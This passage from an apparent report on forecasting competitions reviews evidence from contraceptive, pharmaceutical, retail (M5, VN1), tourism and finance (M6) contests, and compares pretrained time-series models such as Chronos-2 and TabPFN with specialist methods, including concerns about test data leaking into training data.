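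According to *A Novel Hybrid Approach to Contraceptive Demand Forecasting* (2025), 40 participants made nearly 80 submissions to a contraceptive forecasting contest. The winner, Inventec Corporation, used a different model for each forecast horizon, a general technique that needs no knowledge of contraception. The contest was also small (M5 had more than 200 times as many participants), so it is weak evidence about which methods suit medicines.

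USAID asked only for single-number forecasts. A clinic that expects to need 100 packs and orders exactly 100 will run out in about half of all months. To run out only one month in twenty, it needs the 95% quantile of demand. The 2025 paper proposes a way to add probabilities to point forecasts like those from the contest.

### Stock-outs and patent expiry

A forecaster might not notice some features of medicines from the numbers alone. At a small clinic, many products sell nothing in some months, like slow-moving products in shops, and methods for intermittent series can handle this. Stock-outs are harder to handle because sales during them don't show the true demand.

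Suppose patients at a clinic want 100 packs of a medicine a month, but the clinic runs out on day 18 of a 30-day month and records 60 packs used. If a forecaster predicts 60 for the next month and the clinic orders 60, it will run out on day 18 again and record 60 again. The forecast will have zero error, although patients went without 40 packs. An organiser who scores forecasts against recorded use will reward this method, and will score a correct forecast of 100 as 67% too high.

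A forecaster who also has the stock records can estimate real demand as 60 × 30/18 = 100. Here again, subject knowledge helps by improving the data, and any method can then use the corrected series. The scoring must also take this knowledge into account, or the contest will select the wrong method.

A drug's sales history may contain no sign that its patent is about to expire. When the patent ends, other companies can sell cheaper generic versions, and steady branded sales can collapse within months. Only a forecaster who knows the expiry date can expect this.

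Even knowing when a patent expires is not enough to forecast a drug's sales. Buxton, Khammash and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting pharmaceutical life cycles*, found three sales patterns. In one, the generic replaces the brand after the patent expires. In the other two, one product far outsells the other whether or not the patent has expired. A forecaster would need to know which pattern to expect, and that may depend on the drug and on doctors' prescribing habits.

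Marketing researchers have a theory of how new products spread, which resembles the theory of epidemics. In the Bass model, if A people have adopted a product out of M who eventually will, then

new adopters = (p + q × A/M) × (M − A)

Here p is the rate at which people adopt it independently, and q measures how strongly they copy others. With M at 1,000, p at 0.03 and q at 0.4, the first three periods bring 30, 41 and 54 new adopters. As in an epidemic, growth speeds up when adopters influence others and slows when fewer people are left to adopt.

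Nikolopoulos, Buxton and colleagues (2016), in *Forecasting branded and generic pharmaceuticals*, tested the Bass model, a related diffusion model and nine other methods on UK prescription series before and after patents expired. One year ahead, ARIMA was accurate for branded drugs and Holt's method for generics. Two to five years ahead, the naive forecast with drift was the most accurate method.

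The models based on a theory of the market were not the most accurate at either range, and the simplest method was the most accurate at the long range, where theory should matter most. This is probably because forecasters cannot tell from early sales how large the market will become, just as they could not tell town A from town B using the first two weeks of cases. This was one study of one country's prescriptions, not a contest with many entrants, so a better diffusion model may exist. Organisers could test whether patent dates help by running the same methods with and without them, as Genov and colleagues did with weather forecasts.

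## Retail, tourism and finance: whether winning methods carry over

The flu contests repeated the same task every season, so researchers could see whether a winning model won again. Contests in retail, tourism and finance have mostly run once each. Researchers therefore have to compare separate contests, and look at how widely each winning method succeeded within its own contest, to judge whether it would do well on other data from its field.

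### How the M5 winners worked

Teams in the M5 competition forecast 28 days of sales for 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin. Walmart supplied more than five years of daily sales, weekly prices, a calendar of holidays and sporting events, and the days when each state's stores accepted federal food benefits.

*The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that 48% of the 5,507 teams beat the naive forecast. The best of the 24 benchmarks fitted exponential smoothing to each product in each store and added up the results to forecast the totals. Only 7.5% of teams beat it, though 12.2% would have if every team had picked its best submission.

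The winner was YeonJun Im, an undergraduate at a South Korean university, with an error 22.4% lower than that benchmark's. The winners of M3 and M4 had beaten theirs by less than 10%. Im's method worked as follows:

1. Describe each product, store and day by the price, the date, special events, promotions and earlier sales.
2. Train gradient-boosted trees on groups of series, with one model for each of the 10 stores, one for each of the 30 pairs of store and product category, and one for each of the 70 pairs of store and department.
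3. Train two versions of each model, which makes 220 in total. One version forecasts every day from what the forecaster knows at the start. The other forecasts the first day, treats that forecast as real sales, and uses it to forecast the next day.
4. For each product in each store, take the plain average of the six models that cover it.

The models were global, so they could learn from a whole department how a rarely bought product responds to a price cut. Im also fitted the trees to a Tweedie distribution, which resembles the daily sales of a slow-moving product because it puts some probability on exactly zero and has a long tail of larger values. Im chose the final combination by testing candidates on the last four 28-day periods of the data and looking for errors that were low and steady.

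Like Im, three of the other four prize winners used LightGBM, a fast program for building decision trees. The third-placed team averaged the forecasts of 43 neural networks.

Tree models cannot continue a trend. If a department has never sold more than 500 items a day, a tree model will not forecast 550, however steadily sales have been rising. Matthias Anderer, who came second, dealt with this by multiplying the trees' forecasts by factors based on a neural network's forecasts of total sales. Alan Lahoud, who came fifth, rescaled the forecasts so that each department's forecast average daily sales in each store matched its average over the previous 28 days.

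### Where the M5 gains came from

The organisers scored forecasts at twelve equally weighted levels, from the total sales of all ten stores down to one product in one store. Within a level, series with more dollar sales counted for more. The nine broadest levels contained only 154 of the 42,840 series but carried three quarters of the weight.

The table shows the errors of selected entries at three of the twelve levels, divided by the naive forecast's typical one-day error on past data.

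| Entry | Final rank | All ten stores | One department in one store | One product in one store | All twelve levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YeonJun Im | 1 | 0.199 | 0.573 | 0.884 | 0.520 |
| Matthias Anderer | 2 | 0.186 | 0.594 | 0.907 | 0.528 |
| Yunho Jeon and Sihyeon Seong | 3 | 0.236 | 0.600 | 0.875 | 0.536 |
| wyzJack | 6 | 0.248 | 0.584 | 0.875 | 0.544 |
| Daniela A | 28 | 0.162 | 0.679 | 0.892 | 0.561 |

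The top 50 teams beat the exponential smoothing benchmark by 40% on average on total sales, and by about 3% on the three most detailed levels, which cover single products.

Most of this decline is probably unavoidable. Suppose a product sells half a unit a day on average, and purchases are random and independent. Even a forecaster who knows the true average has a typical error of about 0.71 units, and one whose estimate is 20% too high has an error only 1% larger. Across 3,000 such products, total sales average 1,500 units a day, and the typical error from chance alone is about 39 units. An estimate that is 20% too high makes that error nearly eight times as large. A manager planning deliveries to a whole store could therefore gain a lot from M5's winning methods, but one deciding how many packs of a single product to order would gain much less.

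The ranking also changed from level to level, even within one company. Im's entry was the best of the top 50 for departments within stores but only 11th for single products in single stores, where Anderer's was 48th. Makridakis and colleagues cite the 2014 paper on "horses for courses" to support using different methods at different levels.

When the organisers ranked the top 50 entries again, giving every series equal weight, those that originally finished 8th, 10th and 11th did best. Of the five prize-winners, only Jeon and Seong did about as well. So which methods won depended partly on Walmart's most valuable products and the organisers' choice of score, and a retailer with other priorities might prefer a different entry.

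Luck matters here too, because the 154 broad series overlap heavily and all cover the same four weeks in May and June 2016. A team that happened to forecast total sales well in those weeks improved its score at nine levels of aggregation at once. The ranking might have been different in another month, even at Walmart.

### Earlier contests on retail data

Makridakis and colleagues warn that M5's results might not hold for another grocer or another year, for shops selling clothes, medicines or electronics, for online sellers, or for retailers with different discounts and promotions.

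In *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data*, Theodorou, Wang and colleagues ask whether M5's findings apply more widely. It would be encouraging if other retailers' data resembled M5's, but a direct test would be to run the winning programs on another retailer's sales. This is possible because M5's rules required most prize-winners to publish their code.

Before M5, Spiliotis, one of its organisers, and others ran most of the M5 benchmarks on daily product sales from a large Greek retailer. Some machine-learning methods beat Croston's method and its variants, especially when trained as global models, which learn from many series at once. This supports the use of global models beyond the Walmart data used in M5. In M5 itself, however, the standard machine-learning benchmarks did worse than exponential smoothing, so using machine learning did not guarantee a good result.

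Bojer and Meldgaard reviewed six Kaggle contests, four of which used retail data. The table gives the winner's error and the 50th-placed entry's error, each divided by the error of the naive or seasonal naive forecast, whichever was more accurate. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same point in the last season.

| Contest | Series | Winner's methods | Winner's relative error | 50th place |
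|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart departments, weekly (2014) | 3,331 | Exponential smoothing, ARIMA and other statistical methods | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Walmart products around storms, daily (2015) | 255 | Smooth curve plus linear regression | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Rossmann drugstores, daily (2015) | 1,115 | Gradient-boosted trees | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Wikipedia pages, daily (2017) | About 145,000 | Neural networks | 0.73 | 0.82 |
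| Favorita groceries, daily (2018) | About 210,000 | Trees and neural networks | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Restaurants, daily (2018) | 821 | Trees and neural networks | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Walmart supplied the data for the first two contests and for M5, and a different kind of method won each time. In 2014, the winner cleaned each department's sales using patterns learned from all the stores, then applied standard statistical methods. The third-place entry, only 4% behind, lined up the holidays, averaged the two closest weeks of the previous year and adjusted for growth. In 2015, the winner estimated normal sales with a smooth curve and explained the deviations with a regression.

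If the company determined the best method, the same kind of method should have won each time. But the tasks differed in detail and purpose, and the software changed between contests. XGBoost, the first widely successful program for boosted trees, came out after the 2014 contest. Bojer and Meldgaard say it is impossible to know whether statistical methods would still win those two contests today.

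They also found that outside information was more useful for some retail forecasts than others. Promotions and holidays mattered a great deal for Rossmann, while fuel prices, unemployment and temperature did little to improve the forecasts for Walmart's departments. Even in the contest about storms, where entrants had records of the actual weather, the winner said the weather data did not help much.

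The winner's margin in the Rossmann competition also depended heavily on the benchmark. The winner's error was 74% lower than that of the seasonal naive forecast, which ignores promotions, but 31% lower than that of a forecast using the median of past sales for the same store, weekday, year and promotion status.

The strongest evidence that methods carry over between retailers comes from predictions that Bojer and Meldgaard made before M5 had finished. They thought its task closely resembled the one set by Favorita, an Ecuadorian grocery chain. They expected a global model to win, combinations to take the top places, trees and neural networks to beat the standard benchmarks, and leading teams to test their models on held-back data. These predictions largely held for M5's prize-winners. The top three entries were combinations, but the fourth used just one model for each store and week, and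 the fifth just one for each department.

A similar mixture of trees and neural networks won the restaurant contest, and Flusion later used a design from M5 to forecast flu. The method worked outside retail as well as across retailers, so it is hard to call it a retail method. Bojer and Meldgaard attribute its success to the data, which were detailed, often had many zeros, and came with useful outside information or links between series.

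### VN1 and the naive forecast

Nicolas Vandeput, a supply-chain consultant, ran the VN1 forecasting competition in September and October 2024. More than 250 individuals or teams forecast 13 weeks of sales for over 15,000 combinations of product and location from several online sellers. His article in Foresight describes what the top 20 entrants told him about their methods. Tree-based methods did well again, and nine of the eleven entries that beat the naive forecast used LightGBM, often combined with other methods.

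The table shows Vandeput's score for the winner, the 20th-placed entry and the two benchmarks. The score is the total absolute error plus the size of the overall bias, both as a percentage of total sales, and lower is better.

| Entry | Score |
|---|---|
| Winner (LightGBM, ARIMA and a seasonal method) | 46.4% |
| Naive forecast | 50.7% |
| 20th place (LightGBM, Theta and another method) | 52.7% |
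| Average of the last 12 weeks | 80.5% |

The winner's score was only 8.5% lower than the naive forecast's, but 42% lower than the moving average's. One entrant noticed how well the naive forecast did, submitted it unchanged and finished 12th.

The dates explain this. The known sales ended on 1 January 2024, and entrants forecast the weeks from 8 January to 1 April. Suppose a shop sold 100 units a week for eight weeks, 180 a week for the next three and 90 in the last week of the year. The 12-week average is 119 and the naive forecast is 90. If the shop then sells 95 a week, the average is 25% too high and the naive forecast is only 5% too low. If every product had the same error, Vandeput's score would count it twice, once as error and once as bias, so the average would score 50% and the naive forecast 11%.

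Vandeput says naive forecasts usually lose to moving averages, and that this one would probably have done much worse if the test had started a few weeks later. Its result therefore doesn't show that retailers should use the naive forecast. Lahoud's rule, which worked in M5, set sales at the average of the previous 28 days. That suited a forecast that began in late May, but it could have failed in early January, when it would have carried December's sales into the new year.

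Vandeput found that the leading entrants' main skill was testing, adjusting and choosing models quickly. Some top entries used LightGBM's default settings, and how entrants prepared the inputs seemed to matter more than fine-tuning. None of the top 20 reported using knowledge of the business or checking forecasts by hand. They had little to apply such knowledge to, because VN1's data included prices but no records of stock or promotions. Vandeput wants to include both in the next contest because he thinks they have a massive effect on demand. VN1 therefore hardly tested whether retail expertise helps.

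### How popularity affects the list of winners

LightGBM's success in several contests is hard to interpret because the organisers know little about the methods that losing entrants used. In M5, they obtained descriptions of the methods for only 17 of the top 50 teams. Kaggle's discussions and shared programs concentrated on LightGBM, so many of the teams that lost to exponential smoothing probably used it too. If 80% of entrants use a method that is no better than the alternatives, about 80% of the winners will use it.

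Vandeput makes a similar point about VN1. Entrants have limited time, so if someone shares a program on the first day that works reasonably well, many will build on it.

A fair comparison needs each method's success rate, which requires knowing what every team used. The size of the M5 winners' lead is better evidence, since 106 teams beat exponential smoothing by more than 10%. Experts who had studied the field also doubted that machine learning had won M5 by accident. When Alroomi and colleagues asked them why it had done better than statistical methods, they most often pointed to the data set. This fits Bojer and Meldgaard's explanation but adds little support for it, because only 17 experts responded.

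### Tourism: the cost of forecasting the inputs

*The tourism forecasting competition* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2011) compared methods on 1,311 series from tourism bodies and earlier academic studies. Of these, 366 were monthly, 427 quarterly and 518 yearly. Some methods used only past values of the series, while others also used explanatory variables.

Methods that used only past values were more accurate than those that used explanatory variables. On monthly and quarterly data, all three fully automatic methods of this kind gave accurate forecasts, and two also produced prediction intervals that contained the true figure about as often as they should. On yearly data, the naive forecast was hard to beat. According to the 2021 survey by Makridakis and colleagues, explanatory variables helped only for forecasts one step ahead.

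This may seem odd, since people's incomes and the cost of a holiday surely affect how much they travel. But a forecaster who wants to use next year's income must forecast it first. Suppose the growth in visitors is

y = βx + u

where x is the growth in income and u is everything else. If the forecaster ignores income and uses the average growth in visitors, the variance of the error is β²Var(x) + Var(u). If the forecaster predicts income with an error e, unrelated to u, the variance is β²Var(e) + Var(u). Including income therefore helps only if the forecaster can predict it better than its own long-run average would.

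Suppose that β is 2, income growth has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the other influences have one of 3 points.

| What the forecaster knows about income growth | Typical error for visitor growth |
|---|---|
| Exact figure | 3.0 points |
| Forecast with a typical error of 1.5 points | 4.2 points |
| Nothing but the long-run average | 5.0 points |
| Forecast with a typical error of 2.5 points | 5.8 points |

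Real forecasters also have to estimate β, which adds error. A retailer sets its own prices, but a tourist board does not control the variables that matter to it, so it has to forecast them, less accurately with each step into the future.

The tourism result is consistent with the energy contests, in which weather forecasts helped so much in predicting wind and solar power. Meteorologists can predict tomorrow's wind well, and wind determines most of a wind farm's output. A method with explanatory variables may win in one industry and lose in another because the variables are easier to forecast in the first.

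Tourism may differ from other fields in its yearly series. On the yearly data in M1, methods that extended trends ranked well ahead of simple smoothing, which produces a flat forecast. In the tourism data, the naive forecast, which is also flat, was hard to beat. A tourist board that relied on the M1 result could have extended trends that were about to fade. But the two studies used different methods, measures and periods, so only a test of the same methods on both collections could show whether the difference is real.

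Other researchers can easily repeat the comparison of methods that use only past values, because the tourism series are public. *Tourism competition data*, a 2016 blog post, presents them as a package for the statistical program R. It notes that the explanatory variables, which the organisers had received under conditions, are not available for reuse. As a result, nobody can use the same data to check whether a better model would have made those variables useful.

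The main finding is still a reason for tourism forecasters to start with a general method, because the methods that did best contain no knowledge of tourism. A specialised contest was useful for establishing this. M1 and M3 had no explanatory variables, so they could not have tested methods that use them.

### Finance: a field with little to find

In M6, teams forecast how 50 American stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds would rank against each other over the next four weeks. For each asset, they gave the probability that its return would fall in the lowest fifth of the hundred, the second-lowest fifth and so on. The benchmark forecast was 20% for every fifth.

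Makridakis and colleagues scored each forecast with the ranked probability score,

score = (1/5) × Σⱼ (Qⱼ − Fⱼ)²

where j runs from 1 to 5, Fⱼ is the forecast probability that the asset lands in fifth j or lower, and Qⱼ is 1 if it does and 0 if not. A perfect forecast scores zero. The benchmark scores 0.24 when an asset lands in the top or bottom fifth, 0.12 in the second or fourth and 0.08 in the middle, which averages 0.16.

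Most teams did worse than the benchmark, which anyone could match without knowing anything about finance. Of the 163 teams that competed from the first round, 38 (23.3%) beat it over the twelve rounds, none by more than 2.5%. The average team scored about 0.179, against 0.16 for the benchmark. A typical mistake was overconfidence, with events that teams considered very likely happening less often than they predicted. The ranked probability score penalises this heavily. If all five outcomes are equally likely, someone who is certain that an asset will finish in the top fifth scores 0.40 on average, two and a half times the benchmark's error.

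A gain of 2% is small but may be close to the most that is possible. Volatility is fairly persistent, so a fund whose price has recently swung widely is likely to finish near the top or bottom of the ranking, though nobody may be able to tell which. Suppose such a fund's true probabilities of finishing in each fifth of the ranking are 30%, 15%, 10%, 15% and 30%. A forecaster who knew them exactly would score 0.183 on average, less than 3% better than the benchmark's 0.188.

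Three teams beat the benchmark in all twelve rounds. If each team had an even chance in each round, the probability of doing so would be 1 in 4,096, and about 0.04 of the 163 teams would be expected to manage it. So at least a few teams probably had some skill. M6 shows that little about the ranking of assets is predictable, at least over four weeks, but it does not prove that nothing is. The organisers let teams use any data they liked and offered $300,000 in prizes, so a lack of data or incentives does not easily explain the result.

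No type of method clearly dominated either. Among the best 20% of forecasters, 14 teams used machine learning, 12 used time-series methods, 3 relied on judgement to some extent and 5 did not describe their approach clearly. This specialised contest did not reveal a specialist method that investment firms clearly need to consider.

The average forecast of the top 5%, 10% or 15% of teams was more accurate than the best team's. An investor could not have used these averages, because nobody knew at the start which teams would finish at the top. But the average of all 138 teams that submitted their own forecasts also beat the benchmark, which fewer than a quarter of the teams did individually. Averaging probably helped by cancelling out overconfidence. If one team is certain that a stock will do well and another is certain that it will do badly, their average is far less extreme than either forecast.

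The investment results were an even less reliable guide to good methods. Only 47 of the 163 teams beat a benchmark that held all 100 assets in equal amounts, and none did so in every round. The ten best teams by risk-adjusted return earned 32% on average. When the organisers rebuilt these portfolios from the teams' own forecasts, using a standard risk model, the average return fell to 5.2%. They concluded that luck may have played a part and found little evidence of superior insight.

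It is hard to test whether M6's best forecasters would win again. The organisers asked only for brief descriptions of the methods, because they thought experts would stay away if they had to reveal their work in full. As a result, nobody can rerun the winning entries on later prices. The organisers also say the contest would have been better if it had run for two to five years, covering more of the economic cycle.

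Even a skilful method might stop working in finance once others copy it. Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, did far better than the American stock market from 1965 to 2002 but roughly matched it from 2003 to 2022. The M6 organisers think a major reason may be that other investors learned and imitated his principles, though they also mention the company's size and changes in the economy. Retailers face this problem less. If a grocer publishes its method for forecasting milk sales, its customers will go on buying milk as before.

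## Whether one pretrained model can serve every industry

Flusion took its design from a retail contest, but its designers still had to train it on flu data. Developers train a pretrained forecasting model once, on series from many fields. It can then forecast a new series from that series' history without further training, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. If one such model matched the specialists in every field, a hospital, a grocer and a power company could all use it, and industry contests would lose much of their purpose.

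### How a pretrained model forecasts

Amazon released Chronos-2, a model with 120 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, in October 2025. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, describe how it turns a history into a forecast:

1. Rescale the history by subtracting its mean, dividing by its standard deviation and applying a function that compresses extreme values. If the mean is 130 and the standard deviation 10, a value of 150 becomes 1.4 and a freak value of 630 becomes 4.6 instead of 50.
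2. Cut the series into patches of 16 consecutive values. The longest history the model accepts, 8,192 values, becomes 512 patches.
3. Feed the patches to a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which repeatedly updates each patch with a weighted average of the others. The weights depend on what the patches contain, so the same hours last week can count for more than yesterday evening.
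4. Produce 21 quantiles for every future step at once, and undo the rescaling.

In training, the developers hid the end of each series, scored the model's quantile forecasts with the pinball loss, and adjusted the parameters to reduce that loss. They did this about 2.1 million times, with 512 series each time. Like FFORMA, the model learns from many series which forecast suits which shape. But FFORMA uses 42 features of a series to weight nine other methods, while this model makes the forecast itself from the raw values.

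Chronos-2 treats an explanatory variable as another series. The user supplies its past values and, for something like a planned promotion, its future values. The network alternates between comparing patches within one series and comparing different series at the same moment. If sales rose during past promotions, the forecast therefore rises on the days of the next one. Real collections contain few groups of related series to learn this from, so the developers generated millions of artificial groups in which some series drive others, immediately or after a delay.

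The table lists four recent models and draws on *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (Lipiecki and Weron, 2026) and *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026).

| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters | Training data | Explanatory variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai 2 | Salesforce | August 2025 | 11 million | Real and artificial | No |
| Chronos-2 | Amazon | October 2025 | 120 million | Real and artificial | Yes |
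| TabPFN-TS-3 | Prior Labs | May 2026 | 58 million | Artificial only | Yes |
| TimesFM-3 | Google | August 2026 | 330 million | Real and artificial | Yes |

TabPFN-TS-3 differs most from the others. *From Tables to Time* (2025) presents an earlier version, which turns a series into a table with one row per time step. The columns can hold the hour, weekday or temperature, and the model fills in the missing cells in the column being forecast.

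### Standing on broad benchmarks

Developers compare these models on public collections of forecasting tasks. Such a benchmark resembles a general competition, but it never closes and the answers are public. *GIFT-Eval* (2024) introduced a benchmark of 97 tasks, mostly without explanatory variables. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) assembled *fev-bench*, which has 100 tasks from seven fields, 46 with explanatory variables.

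When GIFT-Eval opened, the best entry overall was PatchTST, a neural network that must be trained for each task, according to Salesforce, which built the benchmark. Pretrained models have since taken the top places, and the leader changes every few months. In April 2026 IBM Research announced that its new models led several categories. In July the top entry was *RacineCast-1*, a weighted average of four pretrained models with the same weights for every task. By mid-September the leaderboard had 129 complete entries, according to *TW3Cast* (2026). With that many entrants, part of the leader's margin is luck. Jain and Sen report that TimesFM-3 has the best average rank of any pretrained model on the GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME benchmarks.

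A model's skill score on fev-bench is the average percentage by which its error is below the seasonal naive forecast's. *TabPFN-3* (2026), which predates TimesFM-3, reports scores for single-number forecasts of 35.5% for Chronos-2, 30.6% for TabPFN-TS-3 and 30.2% for TimesFM-2.5. CatBoost, a version of gradient-boosted trees, scored 23.7%, the highest of the methods trained separately for each task.

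Ansari and colleagues also found that Chronos-2 was on average 4.5% behind the best tested model for each task, compared with 10.5% for the runner-up, TimesFM-2.5. This makes Chronos-2 robust in the sense of the M competitions, since a user who knew the best tested model for every task would gain only a few percent by switching. But all the tested models were general, so the figure does not show how much a model built for one industry could add.

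Much of Chronos-2's lead comes from using inputs beyond the series it is forecasting. When Ansari and colleagues made it forecast each series alone, its skill score fell by 4.1 points, to about the level of TimesFM-2.5. Extra inputs can also reduce accuracy. *t0* (2026) tests its own pretrained model on fev-bench with and without explanatory variables. On 11 of the 30 tasks where the variables' future values were known, including them made the forecasts worse, by up to 15% on an electricity series with weather data.

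### Rivals from outside the benchmarks

Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos-2 in five fields against methods that people in those fields use.

| Field | Data | Main rival | Chronos-2 without further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory infections | 31 European countries, weekly | The combined forecast of RespiCast, the European hub | About level one week ahead, better after that |
| Consumer prices | 110 product groups in Germany, monthly | Exponential smoothing, ARIMA and Theta | Better |
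| Exchange of carbon and heat between land and air | 65 measuring sites, daily | Gradient-boosted trees | Better |
| Tourism | 89 quarterly and 555 monthly Australian series | A neural network for series that add up to totals | Better |
| River flow | 1,582 river basins in Germany | Neural networks trained on all the basins | Worse |

Most of these competing methods are also general. Only the infection and river forecasters had built methods specifically for their subjects, and Chronos-2 beat one of those methods and lost to the other.

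The river result was a heavy defeat. Hydrologists score their models with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency,

NSE = 1 − Σ(Yₜ − Fₜ)² / Σ(Yₜ − Ȳ)²

where Ȳ is the river's average flow. A perfect forecast scores 1. The median score was 0.90 for the specialist networks and 0.68 for Chronos-2, so in a river with those scores, the squared error of Chronos-2 would be 3.2 times as large. The specialists also knew each basin's soil and elevation, which Chronos-2 cannot use. Without weather data it scored only 0.15.

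Ansari and colleagues then fine-tuned Chronos-2, training it further on the river data, and it matched the specialist models without the soil and elevation figures. It still needed the hydrologists' data, but not their choice of network. Similarly, a general method caught up on the telephone series after Gardner and Diaz-Saiz adapted it to the data.

The infection result is more favourable. It is also surprising, because Chronos-2 contains no theory of how diseases spread, yet it did best on forecasts more than a week ahead, where such theory should help most. It improved further when it forecast all the countries together. However, the hub's teams forecast live, while Ansari and colleagues ran Chronos-2 afterwards, and most of the 67 test dates came before the model's release. *EpiCastBench* (2026) reports similar success on other epidemic data, with TimesFM and Chronos-2 having the lowest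 median errors. Their advantage was less consistent on short series with many zeros, which are common when a disease is rare.

### Electricity prices

The most demanding tests have been on electricity prices. Lipiecki and Weron forecast hourly prices in Germany, Poland and Spain one day ahead, for every day from 2021 to 2025. Their two specialist models were LEAR, a regression that selects its inputs automatically, and DDNN, a neural network that forecasts a probability distribution for each hour. They retrained DDNN every day on the latest 1,449 days. The table shows the average error of the probability forecasts, which is about twice the average pinball loss.

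| Model | Type | Germany | Poland | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | Pretrained | 9.15 | 9.61 | 8.15 |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | Pretrained | 9.33 | 9.64 | 8.35 |
| DDNN | Specialist | 10.70 | 10.96 | 9.30 |
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | 11.80 | 10.74 | 9.46 |
| LEAR | Specialist | 12.23 | 11.44 | 10.06 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Pretrained | 14.26 | 12.75 | 10.54 |
| Moirai 2 | Pretrained | 16.20 | 13.37 | 11.33 |

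TabPFN-3, a model for tables of any kind, beat the specialist network DDNN by 12% to 15% in every market. Both models used earlier prices, forecasts of demand and renewable output, fuel and carbon prices, and the day of the week, so the comparison isolates the method. But electricity forecasters had chosen those inputs, and Moirai 2, which cannot use them, came last.

Chronos-2 ranks above TabPFN-TS-3 on fev-bench, but its error on these prices was 11% to 26% higher. A company that used the benchmark to choose between them would have picked the less accurate model here.

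A specialist model can suit one kind of decision even where a general model is more accurate. Lipiecki and Weron simulated a trader who buys power in a cheap hour, stores it in a battery and sells it in an expensive one. With no price limits, the trader earned €132,716 in Germany over the five years using the general model, TabPFN-TS-3, and €130,434 using the specialist model, DDNN, a difference of under 2%. With strict limits, which let fewer trades through, the trader earned the most using DDNN in all three countries. Under the strictest limits in Spain, DDNN earned the trader 11% more than TabPFN-TS-3.

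Pan and Ezzat (2026), in *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting*, found a more even result. They first tested four pretrained models on the price track of the 2014 energy contest, where the best would have placed eighth. They then forecast 2025 prices with the same four models and three specialist ones.

| Model | Average error, 2025 prices |
|---|---|
| Average of Chronos-2 and CING-LEAR | 3.92 |
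| Chronos-2, with explanatory variables | 4.11 |
| CING-LEAR, a specialist regression | 4.20 |
| TabPFN-TS (earlier version), with explanatory variables | 4.52 |
| Chronos-2, past prices only | 4.70 |
| DNN, a specialist neural network | 4.94 |
| LEAR | 5.02 |

The best general and specialist models were 2% apart, too little to choose between them on one year of data. Their average beat both, so each captured something the other missed. This is a better reason to keep specialist models than a specialist win would have been, because a company can use both. The other two specialists did worse than Chronos-2 even when Chronos-2 had no explanatory variables.

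Chronos-2 beat TabPFN-TS here but lost to it in Europe. The two studies used different versions of TabPFN, different markets and different inputs, so there may be no single best model even for electricity prices.

### Retail and electricity load

There is less evidence for retail and electricity load. fev-bench includes M5's sales data and load data from all three GEFCom contests, but it compares pretrained models with general methods, such as automatically tuned tree models, rather than with the contests' winning entries. M5's winning programs, most of which are public, would be a much harder test than one tuned tree model.

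Running time also matters to a retailer. *TabPFN-3* lists 235 seconds for TabPFN-TS-3 on fev-bench, against 0.8 seconds for Chronos-2, for about 100 series. At those speeds, forecasting a million products on one machine would take Chronos-2 just over two hours and TabPFN-TS-3 about 27 days. A power company forecasting 24 prices a day can ignore the difference.

### Software that writes a method for each data set

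AI can also build a new method for each problem instead of applying one pretrained model to all of them. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes ERA, a system from Google that needs a data set and a way to score results. A language model writes a program, ERA runs and scores it, and the language model rewrites it to try to improve the score. ERA keeps all the versions in a branching tree and chooses which branch to develop next, so it can return to an older version when a line of changes stops helping. Users can also add ideas from research papers to its instructions.

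ERA wrote programs to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories during the 2024–25 season. For each forecasting period, it chose the program that had done best over the preceding six weeks. Its average weighted interval score was 26, about 10% better than the US hub's combined forecast, which scored 29.

That lead may overstate ERA's advantage. Aygün and colleagues ran the test afterwards, on data as of 1 May 2025, when hospitals had had time to correct their early reports. The hub's teams had to use the first figures. Corrected data alone had been enough to put a Carnegie Mellon model ahead of nearly all its rivals.

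In a second experiment, Aygün and colleagues gave ERA short public descriptions of eight teams' methods and had it write its own versions. Six of the eight scored better than the originals. The two that did worse were based on methods that used outside data, which ERA did not have. So a program could improve on the specialists' coding and tuning but could not make up for missing information.

ERA also produced a single set of forecasting rules for a task that spans many data sets and uses. Such rules give up any gain from adapting to a particular series, while a program chosen on six weeks of one disease's data can overfit to chance patterns in those weeks. In biology, at least, a search on one data set did not overfit badly. Aygün and colleagues had ERA use one data set to develop programs that merge gene-activity data from different laboratories, then tested the programs on six others.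 Of the 87 programs, 40 beat every published method on the benchmark's leaderboard.

One argument for specialised contests is that people put more effort into a single problem. That argument will weaken if such systems keep improving, because effort will be easy to supply. But ERA could work on COVID-19 only because the hub had already defined the target, collected the data, set the scoring rule and published what other teams did, and an industry without a contest has none of these.

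### Whether the test data were in the training data

The main objection to the results of pretrained models is that the models may have been trained on the test data. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 models. Of the 401 data sets they found, only 6% had not been used to train any of the models. Overlaps are also easy to miss because the same data circulate under different names. One collection of household and business electricity readings appears as "ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014", "Electricity" and "ECL".

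A model can also gain from training on series that are only related to the test series. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment on public transport in Madrid. They trained one model on bus, train and road traffic up to the start of the test period, and another on the same series up to the end of it. Neither was trained on metro data. The second model's error on metro traffic was 43% lower, because its training data reflected which weeks of the test period were busy.

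That was nearly a worst case, because almost all the training series resembled the test series. So Meyer and colleagues trained a small network on 484 series, of which only seven, all stock indices, were relevant. One version was trained on index data up to December 2019 and the other on index data through 2020, and both forecast the S&P 500 through the crash of early 2020. The version with the later data had 12% lower error during the crash and no advantage afterwards.

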